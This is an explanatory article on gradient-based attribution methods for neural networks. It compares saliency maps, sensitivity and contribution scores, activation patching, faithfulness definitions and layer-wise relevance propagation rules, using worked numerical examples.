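# Gradient-based attribution: what gradients say about a neural network and what they leave out

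## Three questions about a model's output

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network does with a particular input. Each method takes an input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the network's score for "boat", and gives every part of the input a number for how much it mattered to the output. These numbers, called the attribution, are computed from the gradient, which lists the slope of the output with respect to each input value. These methods spread with the image classifiers of the early 2010s. Researchers now also use them on language models and weather forecasts, and on the internal parts of a model as well as its inputs.

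People want such scores because training sets the values inside a network automatically, and the network can reach high accuracy for a bad reason. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A score for every pixel ought to expose such a shortcut. Whether it does depends on what the score measures, and "how much a part mattered" can mean several things.

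### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. The network passes them through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer.

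A common choice for the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The step looks trivial, but without something like it any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. With W for the weights of a layer, b for its biases and φ for the nonlinear function, a network of three layers computes

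f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Many attribution methods start from the logit rather than the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman generated images to suit a chosen class. They used logits because a class can gain probability when the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score does not rise.

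Language models have the same general form. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), maps each token to a long list of numbers, and refines that list layer by layer using the tokens that came earlier. The model then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Attribution can therefore target the logit for "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in", just as it can target the logit for "boat".

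### One backward pass

A very small network is enough to show where the slopes come from. Let it have two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and two neurons in a single hidden layer:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
f = h₁ + 4h₂

The forward pass gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0, since the sum inside h₂ is −2, so f = 5. The backward pass starts at the output, where f rises by 1 for each unit of h₁ and by 4 for each unit of h₂. It then goes through the ReLUs, which have slope 1 where their sum is positive and 0 where it is negative, so the signal passes through h₁ but not h₂. The path through h₁ has weights 2 and −1, so the gradient of f at this input is (2, −1).

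This is the chain rule of calculus. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give its general form for networks in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The slope of an output with respect to an input is found by multiplying the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each path between them, then adding up the products over all paths. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, reuses calculations shared between paths and computes the slopes for all inputs in one backward pass. Training uses the same algorithm to compute slopes with respect to the weights, whereas attribution holds the weights fixed and computes slopes with respect to the input.

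Gradients take far less computation than the obvious alternative, which is to alter one feature at a time and rerun the network. An image of 200 by 200 pixels would need 40,000 runs, and Ancona and colleagues note that methods of this kind can take hours on a single image.

### What "infinitesimal" means

The gradient supports a prediction about nearby inputs. If d is a list of changes, one for each input, then

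f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x, and the dot tells the reader to multiply each slope by the change in its input and add the results. This is the first-order Taylor approximation. It replaces the network, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a plain weighted sum.

In the small network above, raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 should raise the output by 2 × 0.1, from 5 to 5.2, and it does. Raising x₂ from 1 to 4 should lower the output by 3, to 2, but the true output is 6, so the approximation gets both the size and the direction of the change wrong. This happens because the sum inside h₂ turns positive once x₂ passes 3, and h₂, which had no effect on the slopes before, starts adding four times its value to the output.

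The gradient describes infinitesimal changes. As d shrinks towards zero, the approximation's error becomes negligible even compared with d, but there is no such guarantee for a change of any fixed size. How far the approximation holds depends on the network and the input. Here it is exact for changes in x₂ until x₂ reaches 3. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such scores infinitesimal counterfactuals and leaves open whether attribution should rest on changes so small.

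Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a picture called a saliency map. They computed the slope of a class score with respect to every pixel, dropped the sign, kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels, and arranged the results in the shape of the image. Bright spots are pixels where a small change would move the score the most. They wrote that one could expect such pixels to lie on the object, but the definition of the map does not guarantee this. Ancona and colleagues point out that, because the sign is dropped, the map does not separate pixels that count for the class from pixels that count against it.

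The viewer of a map also has to do part of the explaining. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, class the map as an implicit explanation, a mask over the input that people turn into a sentence such as "the model made this prediction because it focused on this part". People can read that "because" as an answer to more than one question.

### Sensitivity, contribution and processing

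Someone who asks why a model gave an output may want to know how the output would change if a feature changed slightly. This is the output's sensitivity to the feature, which the gradient measures by definition. They may instead want to know each feature's contribution, meaning how much of the output is due to it. Or they may want to know what information the model encodes between the input and the output, and what steps it uses to process that information.

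Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a car detector to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. Sensitivity analysis deals with what would make an image more or less car-like. Contribution concerns what makes it a car in the first place, which they consider the more basic question.

Sensitivity and contribution can rank features differently even in a simple model. Take f = 2a + 10b, with a = 30 and b = 1, so that f = 70. The slopes are 2 for a and 10 for b, so b ranks first by sensitivity. But a contributes 60 of the total and b contributes 10, so a ranks first by contribution. Both rankings are correct. The slope of b is 10 whatever the value of b, so it describes the model rather than how much b contributed to this particular output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*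 (2024) reports the same pattern in a trained network. Plain gradients gave features with a linear effect a score close to one every time, and the paper concludes that plain gradients are unsuitable for measuring what a feature contributed to an individual prediction.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between slopes and contributions with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, one returning 1.05 dollars per dollar and the other 10. Judging by the slopes, an extra dollar should go into the investment that returns 10. But if the person starts with 100,000 dollars in the low-return investment and 1,000 in the high-return one, the low-return investment contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses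 the two words the other way round, so "sensitivity" and "contribution" are less ambiguous.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, notes that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output alone. In a forecast of rainfall from temperature, sensitivity would be in millimetres per degree and contribution in millimetres.

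Contribution, unlike sensitivity, has to be measured from a baseline. The figures of 60 and 10 use a baseline of zero for both a and b. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives the general rule that a feature's contribution in a linear model is its distance from the baseline multiplied by its slope. If a is usually 28 and we use that as its baseline, keeping b's at zero, then a contributes 4 and b contributes 10. The ranking flips again, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

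An example in the geoscience study shows how easy it is to assume a baseline without noticing. For the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), the study assigns the whole output of 1 to X₂, because sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1. This treats each term of the formula as the contribution of the feature inside it. If the baseline is (0, 0), neither feature has changed, so neither contributes anything, and the output of 1 is the function's value at the baseline.

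In a nonlinear network, sensitivity and contribution can differ widely. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations. Its state circles within one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing region, two of the three variables are close to zero, and a small change in either can send the forecast to the other lobe, so the gradient is large. A simple estimate of contribution multiplies each variable's gradient by its value, which gives those two variables scores close to zero there. Across 500 sampled states, the correlation between the gradients and these contribution scores lay between −0.08 and 0.02, which is effectively no correlation. It rose to at most 0.35 when signs were ignored. A system with three inputs is far simpler than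 an image, but it shows that two sound methods can disagree almost completely on one accurate network because they measure different things.

Neither the slopes nor the contributions describe the steps of a computation. One program could evaluate 2a + 10b by working out 60 and 10 and adding them, while another could first compute a + 5b, which is 35, and then double it. Both programs have the same slopes and contributions, so telling them apart requires looking at the intermediate values. Montavon and colleagues openly accept this limit, seeking a functional understanding of the model's behaviour rather than an account of its inner workings.

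Those workings are the subject of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) contrasts the older question of why a model made a particular decision with the question of how it solves a general class of problems. It cites a small network, similar in style to a language model, that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A score for each of the two numbers being added could not have revealed that method.

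### Activation patching

Activation patching is a direct experimental test for questions about processing. The experimenter replaces the value of one component, such as a neuron or a layer's output, with its value on another input and measures the change in the model's output.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the test for other components shows where in the model this information matters.

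The choice of prompts determines which components the test can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a component that represents only the language would have the same value in both runs, and swapping it would not change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest finding such a component by patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

The result of a swap also depends on its direction. Suppose an output appears only when two components, A and B, both work. Copying a working value of A into a run where both have failed restores nothing, so A looks irrelevant, but copying a failed value of A into a working run destroys the output. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat a swap that restores behaviour as evidence that a component is sufficient, and one that breaks behaviour as evidence that it is necessary.

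Patching also differs from reading what a component contains. Lincroft and colleagues translated the internal state at the word "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt into vocabulary scores partway through the model. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, but moving that state into the Colosseum prompt still changed the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

The drawback is that each replacement normally needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many replacements at once, but the estimate has the same limits as the Taylor approximation. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of work on the internals of networks, warns that gradient explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation and cannot directly provide causal explanations.

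### Four views of what to explain

Researchers disagree about which of these questions an explanation should answer, and four broad views have formed.

- The plain gradient is the right explanation of sensitivity: Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels this way, and Higgs and colleagues equate the gradient with a sensitivity measure long familiar in weather forecasting.
- An explanation should divide up the output itself among the features, which is the position of Montavon and colleagues and of others who work on layer-wise relevance propagation.
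- Gradients should be averaged along a path from a baseline to the input, as Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed with integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).
- An explanation should show how the model processes and encodes information, the aim that Sharkey and colleagues set out for mechanistic interpretability.

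## The view that the gradient is the right explanation of sensitivity

Supporters of the plain gradient use it only to measure sensitivity, which it does exactly. It also takes little compute, since one backward pass gives the gradient for every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that gradients have well-understood properties and need no reference value. Measuring contributions does require a reference value to represent an absent feature, so someone must decide, for instance, whether a missing patch of a photograph should be black, grey or blurred.

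A gradient depends on the units chosen for each input. A model of house prices has a slope 100 times larger for a length in metres than for the same length in centimetres. Pixels share a scale, so ranking them by slope is fairly safe, but a ranking of age against blood pressure depends on how the analyst scales each one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) claims that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that its scores are meaningful only relative to them. This dependence on units shows that the claim applies to the gradient too.

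### Molecules and photographs

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of a class probability as the explanation of a single decision. With two classes, and p(x) for the probability of the positive one, their "explanation vector" at an input x₀ is

η(x₀) = ∇p(x₀)

This vector keeps the sign of each slope, unlike a saliency map. Most methods of the time ranked features for a whole dataset, which can hide differences between cases. In a small test on iris flowers, the classifier separated one species from two others. The gradients for petal size had opposite signs for those two, because one had smaller petals than the target species and the other had larger ones.

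Baehrens and colleagues worked mainly with a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that outputs probabilities and whose gradient has an explicit formula. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a smooth approximation and took its gradient. None of these classifiers was a deep network. They used such an approximation to study a classifier of handwritten 2s and 8s, editing each digit in equal steps along its explanation vector. Some 2s gained the strokes they lacked and became 8s, but other digits never reached the opposite class. Such failures are unsurprising, because the vector was computed from the original image and stayed fixed as the image changed.

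Their largest test concerned chemical compounds that cause mutations in DNA. They trained a model on 2,000 compounds, describing each by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 others. The 142 substructures included ten that chemists already knew to promote mutations and five known to counteract them. Nine of the ten had mainly positive gradients, and all five of the others had negative ones. The exception was too rare in the data for the model to learn its effect. Epoxides, one of the ten, had positive gradients in most compounds but slightly negative ones in steroids, where chemists already knew that epoxides do not promote mutations.

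This is good evidence that the slopes reflected real chemistry the model had learned. But Baehrens and colleagues also concluded that adding a harmful substructure would raise the predicted probability. Substructures come in whole numbers, so that conclusion uses the slope at a single point to predict the effect of a full-unit change.

They also described a case where the gradient fails. Suppose three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row and the middle one has a class of its own. The probability of that class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though horizontal position decides the class. Second derivatives can recover the direction that matters there, but they do not help where the probability is completely flat.

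Simonyan and colleagues brought the gradient to deep image classifiers, with a network that they trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their argument began with a linear model, whose class score for an image I is

S(I) = w·I + b

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" states that in a linear model with weights w, the size of each weight defines the importance of the corresponding pixel. For a deep network, it uses a linear Taylor approximation around one image, so the gradient takes the place of w.

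To see whether the resulting saliency maps were useful, they entered them in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to separate the two. The method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Although the network had learned only from class labels, the method still beat their entry from the previous year, which had learned from labelled object positions and had an error of 50.0%.

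Large gradients evidently fall on objects often enough to help locate them, but this doesn't show that a gradient map correctly describes what the network relies on. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map will highlight the snow and do badly in a contest for locating dogs.

### A theorem about faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, but researchers have long used the word loosely. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defines it exactly in two ways, for classifiers with continuous features and a differentiable output C(x).

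The first, local qualitative faithfulness, concerns only signs. For each input there must be some distance ε > 0 such that, when a single feature changes by less than ε:

- if its score is positive, raising the feature raises C and lowering it lowers C;
- if its score is negative, the reverse holds.

Gradients meet this condition. Potyka and colleagues also proved that if another method meets it, that method's scores never have the opposite sign to the gradient, although the gradient may be zero where a score is positive or negative. They call all such methods qualitatively equivalent to the gradient.

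"Equivalent" is too strong a word for this result. The definition places no condition on a score of zero, so a method that gives every feature a score of zero is also faithful. The slope can also be zero where the output depends on the feature. Let φ be the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and let C(x) = φ(x³). At x = 0 the classifier's output increases with x, so a score of +1 is faithful, but the slope there is zero.

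The second meaning, local quantitative faithfulness, is much stricter. For a list of changes h and a list of scores s, it requires

C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

The error e must shrink faster than the change in the input, as it does in the Taylor approximation. Only the gradient satisfies this condition, because the condition is the standard definition of a derivative with s in the gradient's place.

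If a score must describe the effect of a larger change, the right score is no longer the gradient. For example, f(x) = x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3. If the feature drops to zero, the output falls by 9, or 3 per unit, so the right score for that change is 3. The slope would predict a fall of 18. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that quantitative faithfulness could take other forms.

They also show why they settled for a local definition. The classifier φ(x²) gives about 0.56 at x = −0.5, falls to 0.50 at x = 0 and climbs to 0.73 at x = 1. Raising x from −0.5 can therefore lower or raise the output, depending on the size of the increase. The negative slope at x = −0.5 has the right sign for any increase smaller than 1, but at x = −0.05 the same holds only for increases smaller than 0.1. The definition guarantees that the sign is right for small enough increases, but doesn't specify how small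 they must be.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a general limit of this kind for explanations that replace a model with a simpler one near some input. However accurate the simple model is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any model of its type could achieve over all inputs. The proof finds the input where the explanation is most wrong and takes the line from the original input to that point as the new neighbourhood. The theorem is informative when the original model is strongly curved, but if both the model and the explanation are linear, the bound is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

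Other researchers therefore define faithfulness by the changes that people care about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls scores faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, such as masking words, and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe smaller changes than the ones people care about. Methods that remove features fail the second if the model wasn't trained on such inputs.

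Potyka and colleagues' experiments depend on the same choice of definition. They trained logistic regression models, which apply φ to a weighted sum, on data about banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes, and compared the ranking of features by weight with the rankings from several methods. The gradient rankings matched the weight rankings perfectly. LIME, which fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, came close, with average rank correlations of at least 0.976. SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a formula from game theory, had correlations between −0.07 and 0.27. Potyka and colleagues concluded that SHAP does not capture the classifier's true behaviour.

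But the weights of a linear model are its slopes, so this comparison treats sensitivity as the correct answer. SHAP estimates contributions, which also depend on the feature values, and section 1 showed how much sensitivities and contributions can differ in a linear model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately for this reason. The timings are less open to dispute. Gradients took at most 0.32 milliseconds, and SHAP took between 178 and 3,168 milliseconds.

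### From a list of slopes to a picture

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* states that an image gradient gives the true relative changes in the prediction for "per-pixel, independent infinitesimal counterfactuals", where a counterfactual is a what-if version of the same image. In the book's example, raising the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%.

Each of the three qualifiers leaves something out. "Per-pixel" means that the change is to one pixel's brightness, whereas a person would ask about an ear or a tail. "Independent" means that the other pixels stay fixed, although neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together. Changing inputs separately can miss their joint effect: f = x₁x₂ has zero slope in both inputs at (0, 0), yet raising both to 1 raises the output to 1. "Infinitesimal" means that the change is smaller than the step from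 232 to 233, which is the smallest an ordinary image file can store. The book concludes that gradients cannot give a flawless list of a prediction's causes, and calls the question behind them "oddly artificial".

Drawing the slopes as a map discards more information. One common recipe comes from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The recipe adds up the absolute slopes across each pixel's colour channels, subtracts the smallest total in the image, and divides by the range from that total to the 99th percentile. Anything above 1 then becomes 1. This cap keeps a few extreme pixels from leaving the rest of the map black, but it makes those pixels look equally important.

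If a grey image has three pixels with slopes of −4, 0 and 2, the map without the cap shows 1, 0 and 0.5. Slopes of −0.04, 0 and 0.02 produce the same map, although the output is 100 times less sensitive. Because the map drops the signs, it fails even the weaker of Potyka and colleagues' two conditions, since the first pixel has a positive score but a negative effect. Their theorem supports the signed list of slopes that Baehrens and colleagues used, but not the usual map.

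### Two objections

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used the linear model to argue against the gradient. If f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image, so the map is the same for a photograph of a robin and a photograph of a truck and cannot show what mattered in either. Vedaldi had also co-written the 2013 saliency paper, which used the same linear model to justify the method.

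Fong and Vedaldi attribute the problem to the kind of change the gradient measures. It covers arbitrary small changes to the image, and in a linear model the effect of these changes does not depend on the starting image. They think this problem persists in a weaker form in deep networks and may explain why saliency maps highlight apparently empty regions. They instead study what happens when parts of the image fade out. For a linear model, the slope with respect to fading a pixel is the pixel's weight multiplied by its value, which varies from image to image.

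One reply draws on Ancona and colleagues, who treat slopes and contributions as answers to separate questions. A given small change to a linear model's input has the same effect everywhere, so a sensitivity map that varied between images would be wrong. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) treats this constancy as desirable. It argues that wherever a network is locally linear, the map should depend on the weights and bias that apply there and only weakly on the input. It also proves that, in general, no map can combine this property with completeness, the requirement that the scores account for the output. Plain gradients, for example, are 2 for both 2x and 2x + 5, so the gradient and the input together are not enough to determine the output.

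Other users need the slope. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives an example that amounts to f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), with a baseline of zero. The features' contributions to the output are (1, 1), but raising both features by the same amount leaves the forecast unchanged. Someone who wants to know how to change the forecast needs the gradient, (1, −1). The contributions are correct, but it would be a mistake to read them as directions for changing the features.

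Someone who defends the gradient this way can no longer present the map as a picture of what the model used in this particular image, which is how many viewers read it.

The other objection is almost the reverse of Fong and Vedaldi's, which counts the gradient's constancy against it. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a saliency map is only a local explanation and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. Lipton contrasted this with linear models, which describe relationships that hold everywhere.

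The small network from section 1 shows how abruptly the gradient can change. With x₁ at 3, moving x₂ from 2.99 to 3.01 switches on the second neuron. The output barely changes, from 3.01 to 3.03, but the gradient goes from (2, −1) to (−2, 3), so both signs flip.

Defenders answer that the change in the gradient reflects a real change in the model. The slopes on the two sides of the switch do differ. Lipton objects that they do not describe the whole function, but no slope at a single point could. Potyka and colleagues argue that scores should be stable only where the model is stable, and they blame much of the reported instability on discrete data such as words and whole-number pixel values. Discrete data cannot be the full explanation, because the small network has continuous inputs and its gradient still flips. That network also lies partly outside their theorem, since a ReLU network has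 no gradient at the exact point where a neuron switches on.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise says that a faithful explanation should be sensitive where the model is. It suggests making the model itself more robust, citing evidence that robust models have more stable explanations. This takes extra training time and produces a different model from the one the user wanted to understand.

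## The view that an explanation should divide up the output

When a classifier gives a photograph a high score for "boat", Sebastian Bach, Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and their colleagues want to know how much of the score each pixel contributed. They consider sensitivity the wrong quantity for explaining a decision, because it shows which pixel changes would raise the score.

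### The value of the output and its variation

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a photograph in which yellow flowers cover part of a rooster. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the rooster score, so a sensitivity map marks the flowers. The flowers are not evidence of a rooster, so a map of contributions should mark the red comb and wattle instead. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe a photograph of a scooter for which the sensitivity map highlights the empty street, where adding motorbike-like shapes would raise the score.

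The two kinds of score also have different totals. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues score features by their squared slopes, which add up to the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how steep the function is at the input. In the linear model f = 2a + 10b from section 1, the squared slopes are 4 and 100, which total 104 for every input, whereas the contributions of 60 and 10 add up to the output of 70.

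This shows that slopes are not shares of the output, but it gives no way to find the shares in a nonlinear network, and it assumes that zero is the natural starting point. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) assumes a classifier whose output is positive if the object is present and negative if it is absent, so that zero marks the greatest uncertainty. A softmax classifier has no such zero, because adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Dividing up the logit for "boat" may therefore mean dividing up an arbitrary constant along with the evidence.

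Early experiments favoured contributions. Samek and colleagues replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches in 5,040 photographs with random values, starting with the patches that a map ranked highest. The classifier's score fell faster when the ranking came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the group's own method, than when it came from sensitivities. Deleting words from 4,154 newsgroup posts gave a similar result. In a post about medicine, LRP also marked "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against the medical topic, which the sensitivity scores could not do because they had no sign. However, replacing a patch is a large change, and sensitivities describe small ones. The test therefore favours contributions for much the same reason that Potyka and colleagues' comparison with a linear model's weights favoured slopes.

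### Gradient times input

The simplest way to turn slopes into contributions is to multiply each slope by the value of its input:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The small network from section 1 had inputs (3, 1), gradient (2, −1) and output 5. Its scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to 5.

Gradient × input scores each input by multiplying it by its gradient. In a ReLU network without biases, these scores add up to the output, because scaling all the inputs up from zero makes the output grow in proportion. A bias breaks this property. For example, ReLU(x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3, but its gradient there is 1, so x scores 3. The difference of −1 comes from the bias.

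Multiplying by the input gives every pixel with the value zero a score of zero. If black is zero, the scores cannot show that a black pupil helped the network recognize an eye. Ancona and colleagues note that the multiplication often makes maps sharper, and that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues took another route to a division of the output, working backwards through the network one layer at a time. They call a neuron's share of the output its relevance. The basic procedure is:

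1. Run the network on the input and save every activation.
2. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to its own value, f(x).
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one added to the neuron's sum.
4. Add up what each neuron in the lower layer receives, and repeat until the relevance reaches the input.

Let z_ij = a_i w_ij be what neuron i adds to neuron j, its activation times the connecting weight, and let z_j be the sum of these amounts over all i. Then

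R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

Each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays equal to f(x) at every layer. This conservation is a layer-by-layer form of completeness. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

In the small network, the output neuron has relevance 5. All of its value came from h₁, so h₁ receives 5 and h₂ receives 0. The sum inside h₁ was 6 − 1 = 5, with 6 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. So x₁ receives 6/5 of h₁'s relevance, which is 6, and x₂ receives −1/5, which is −1.

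These scores are the same as gradient times input. Suppose a neuron's relevance is its activation times its slope, R_j = a_j c_j. In an active ReLU neuron, a_j equals z_j, so they cancel in the formula and leave R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij c_j. By the chain rule, the sum is the slope of the output with respect to a_i. R_i is therefore also activation times slope, and the same holds at each earlier layer, back to the input.

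*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proved this equivalence for piecewise linear activations. Ancona and colleagues, who credit earlier proofs, showed that it holds when every nonlinear function in the network is a ReLU. z_j must also include the biases. Otherwise the bias's share goes to the inputs, so for ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, x receives 2 instead of 3. The attributions then sum to the output, but the equivalence no longer holds.

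For other nonlinear functions, Ancona and colleagues proved that basic LRP replaces the slope φ′(z) in the chain rule with the ratio φ(z)/z. For tanh, which levels off at 1, the slope at z = 2 is only 0.07, but the ratio is 0.48. This ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so basic LRP still gives credit to a neuron that has levelled off. The logistic function equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that basic LRP did not produce meaningful scores in networks with such functions.

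The equivalence weakens one of the early arguments for LRP. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents LRP as a method that does not use gradients and avoids their abrupt changes. On a ReLU network, the basic rule doesn't compute gradients, but it gives the same scores as gradient times input. In the small network, the tiny step in x₂ that flipped the signs of both slopes in section 2 also changes these scores from (6, −2.99) to (−6, 9.03). Any advantage LRP has over gradient times input must therefore come from its other rules.

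### Other rules for the same relevance

Conservation restricts only the total, and researchers have proposed many ways to divide it. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α z⁺_ij / z⁺_j − β z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺_ij is z_ij if that is positive and zero otherwise, z⁻_ij is z_ij if that is negative and zero otherwise, and z⁺_j and z⁻_j are their sums. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 counts only positive contributions, which gives the z⁺-rule. The γ-rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ, so it moves from the basic rule towards the z⁺-rule as γ grows.

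The table applies five rules to h₁, which has relevance 5 and contributions of 6 from x₁ and −1 from x₂.

| Rule | How it divides the relevance | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | In proportion to the contributions | 6 | −1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | Positive contributions count double | 5.45 | −0.45 |
| z⁺-rule | Only positive contributions count | 5 | 0 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Positive inputs share 10, negative inputs share −5 | 10 | −5 |
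| w²-rule | In proportion to the squared weights | 4 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 5, but x₂ gets a negative score under three of the rules, zero under the z⁺-rule and a positive score under the w²-rule. Another common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to z_j to prevent division by a value near zero. As a result, relevance is no longer exactly conserved. With ε = 1, the scores are 5 and −0.83, which add up to 4.17 instead of 5.

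Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, define it as a set of constraints that many solutions can satisfy. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that giving every pixel an equal share, or giving the whole output to the first pixel, would still produce non-negative scores with the right total.

Users choose rules by experience. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one image network, while the z⁺-rule was more stable on a deeper one. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no single rule suits every model, and that α = 2 and β = 1 gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". Sharpness is not evidence that a heatmap is correct. The γ-rule adds a setting for each layer, and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022)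 warns that these settings can strongly affect measured quality.

The tutorial suggests a more objective way to choose a rule, by deleting the highest-scoring features first and picking the rule for which the output falls fastest. This gives a user a reason to prefer one rule, but a good result on the same deletion test is then not independent evidence for it.

### The deep Taylor justification

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the rules instead of choosing them by trial. It starts from a root point, which is an input that gives an output of zero and is close to the original. For a photograph that a network classifies as "building", this could be the same photograph with the building blurred. Each pixel's score is the change in its value from the root point to the original, multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel at the root point.

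Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible. Montavon and colleagues therefore look for a separate root for each neuron, treating the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations one layer below. For h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), every point with 2x₁ = x₂ is a root, and several of the rules in the table correspond to particular choices:

- Reducing only the input that contributes positively leads from (3, 1) to (0.5, 1). The change of 2.5 in x₁ times its slope of 2 gives 5, and x₂ has not changed, so the scores are (5, 0), as in the z⁺-rule.
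- The nearest root is (1, 2). The changes are 2 and −1, the slopes are 2 and −1, and the scores are (4, 1), as in the w²-rule.
- The point (0, 0) gives (6, −1), as in the basic rule.

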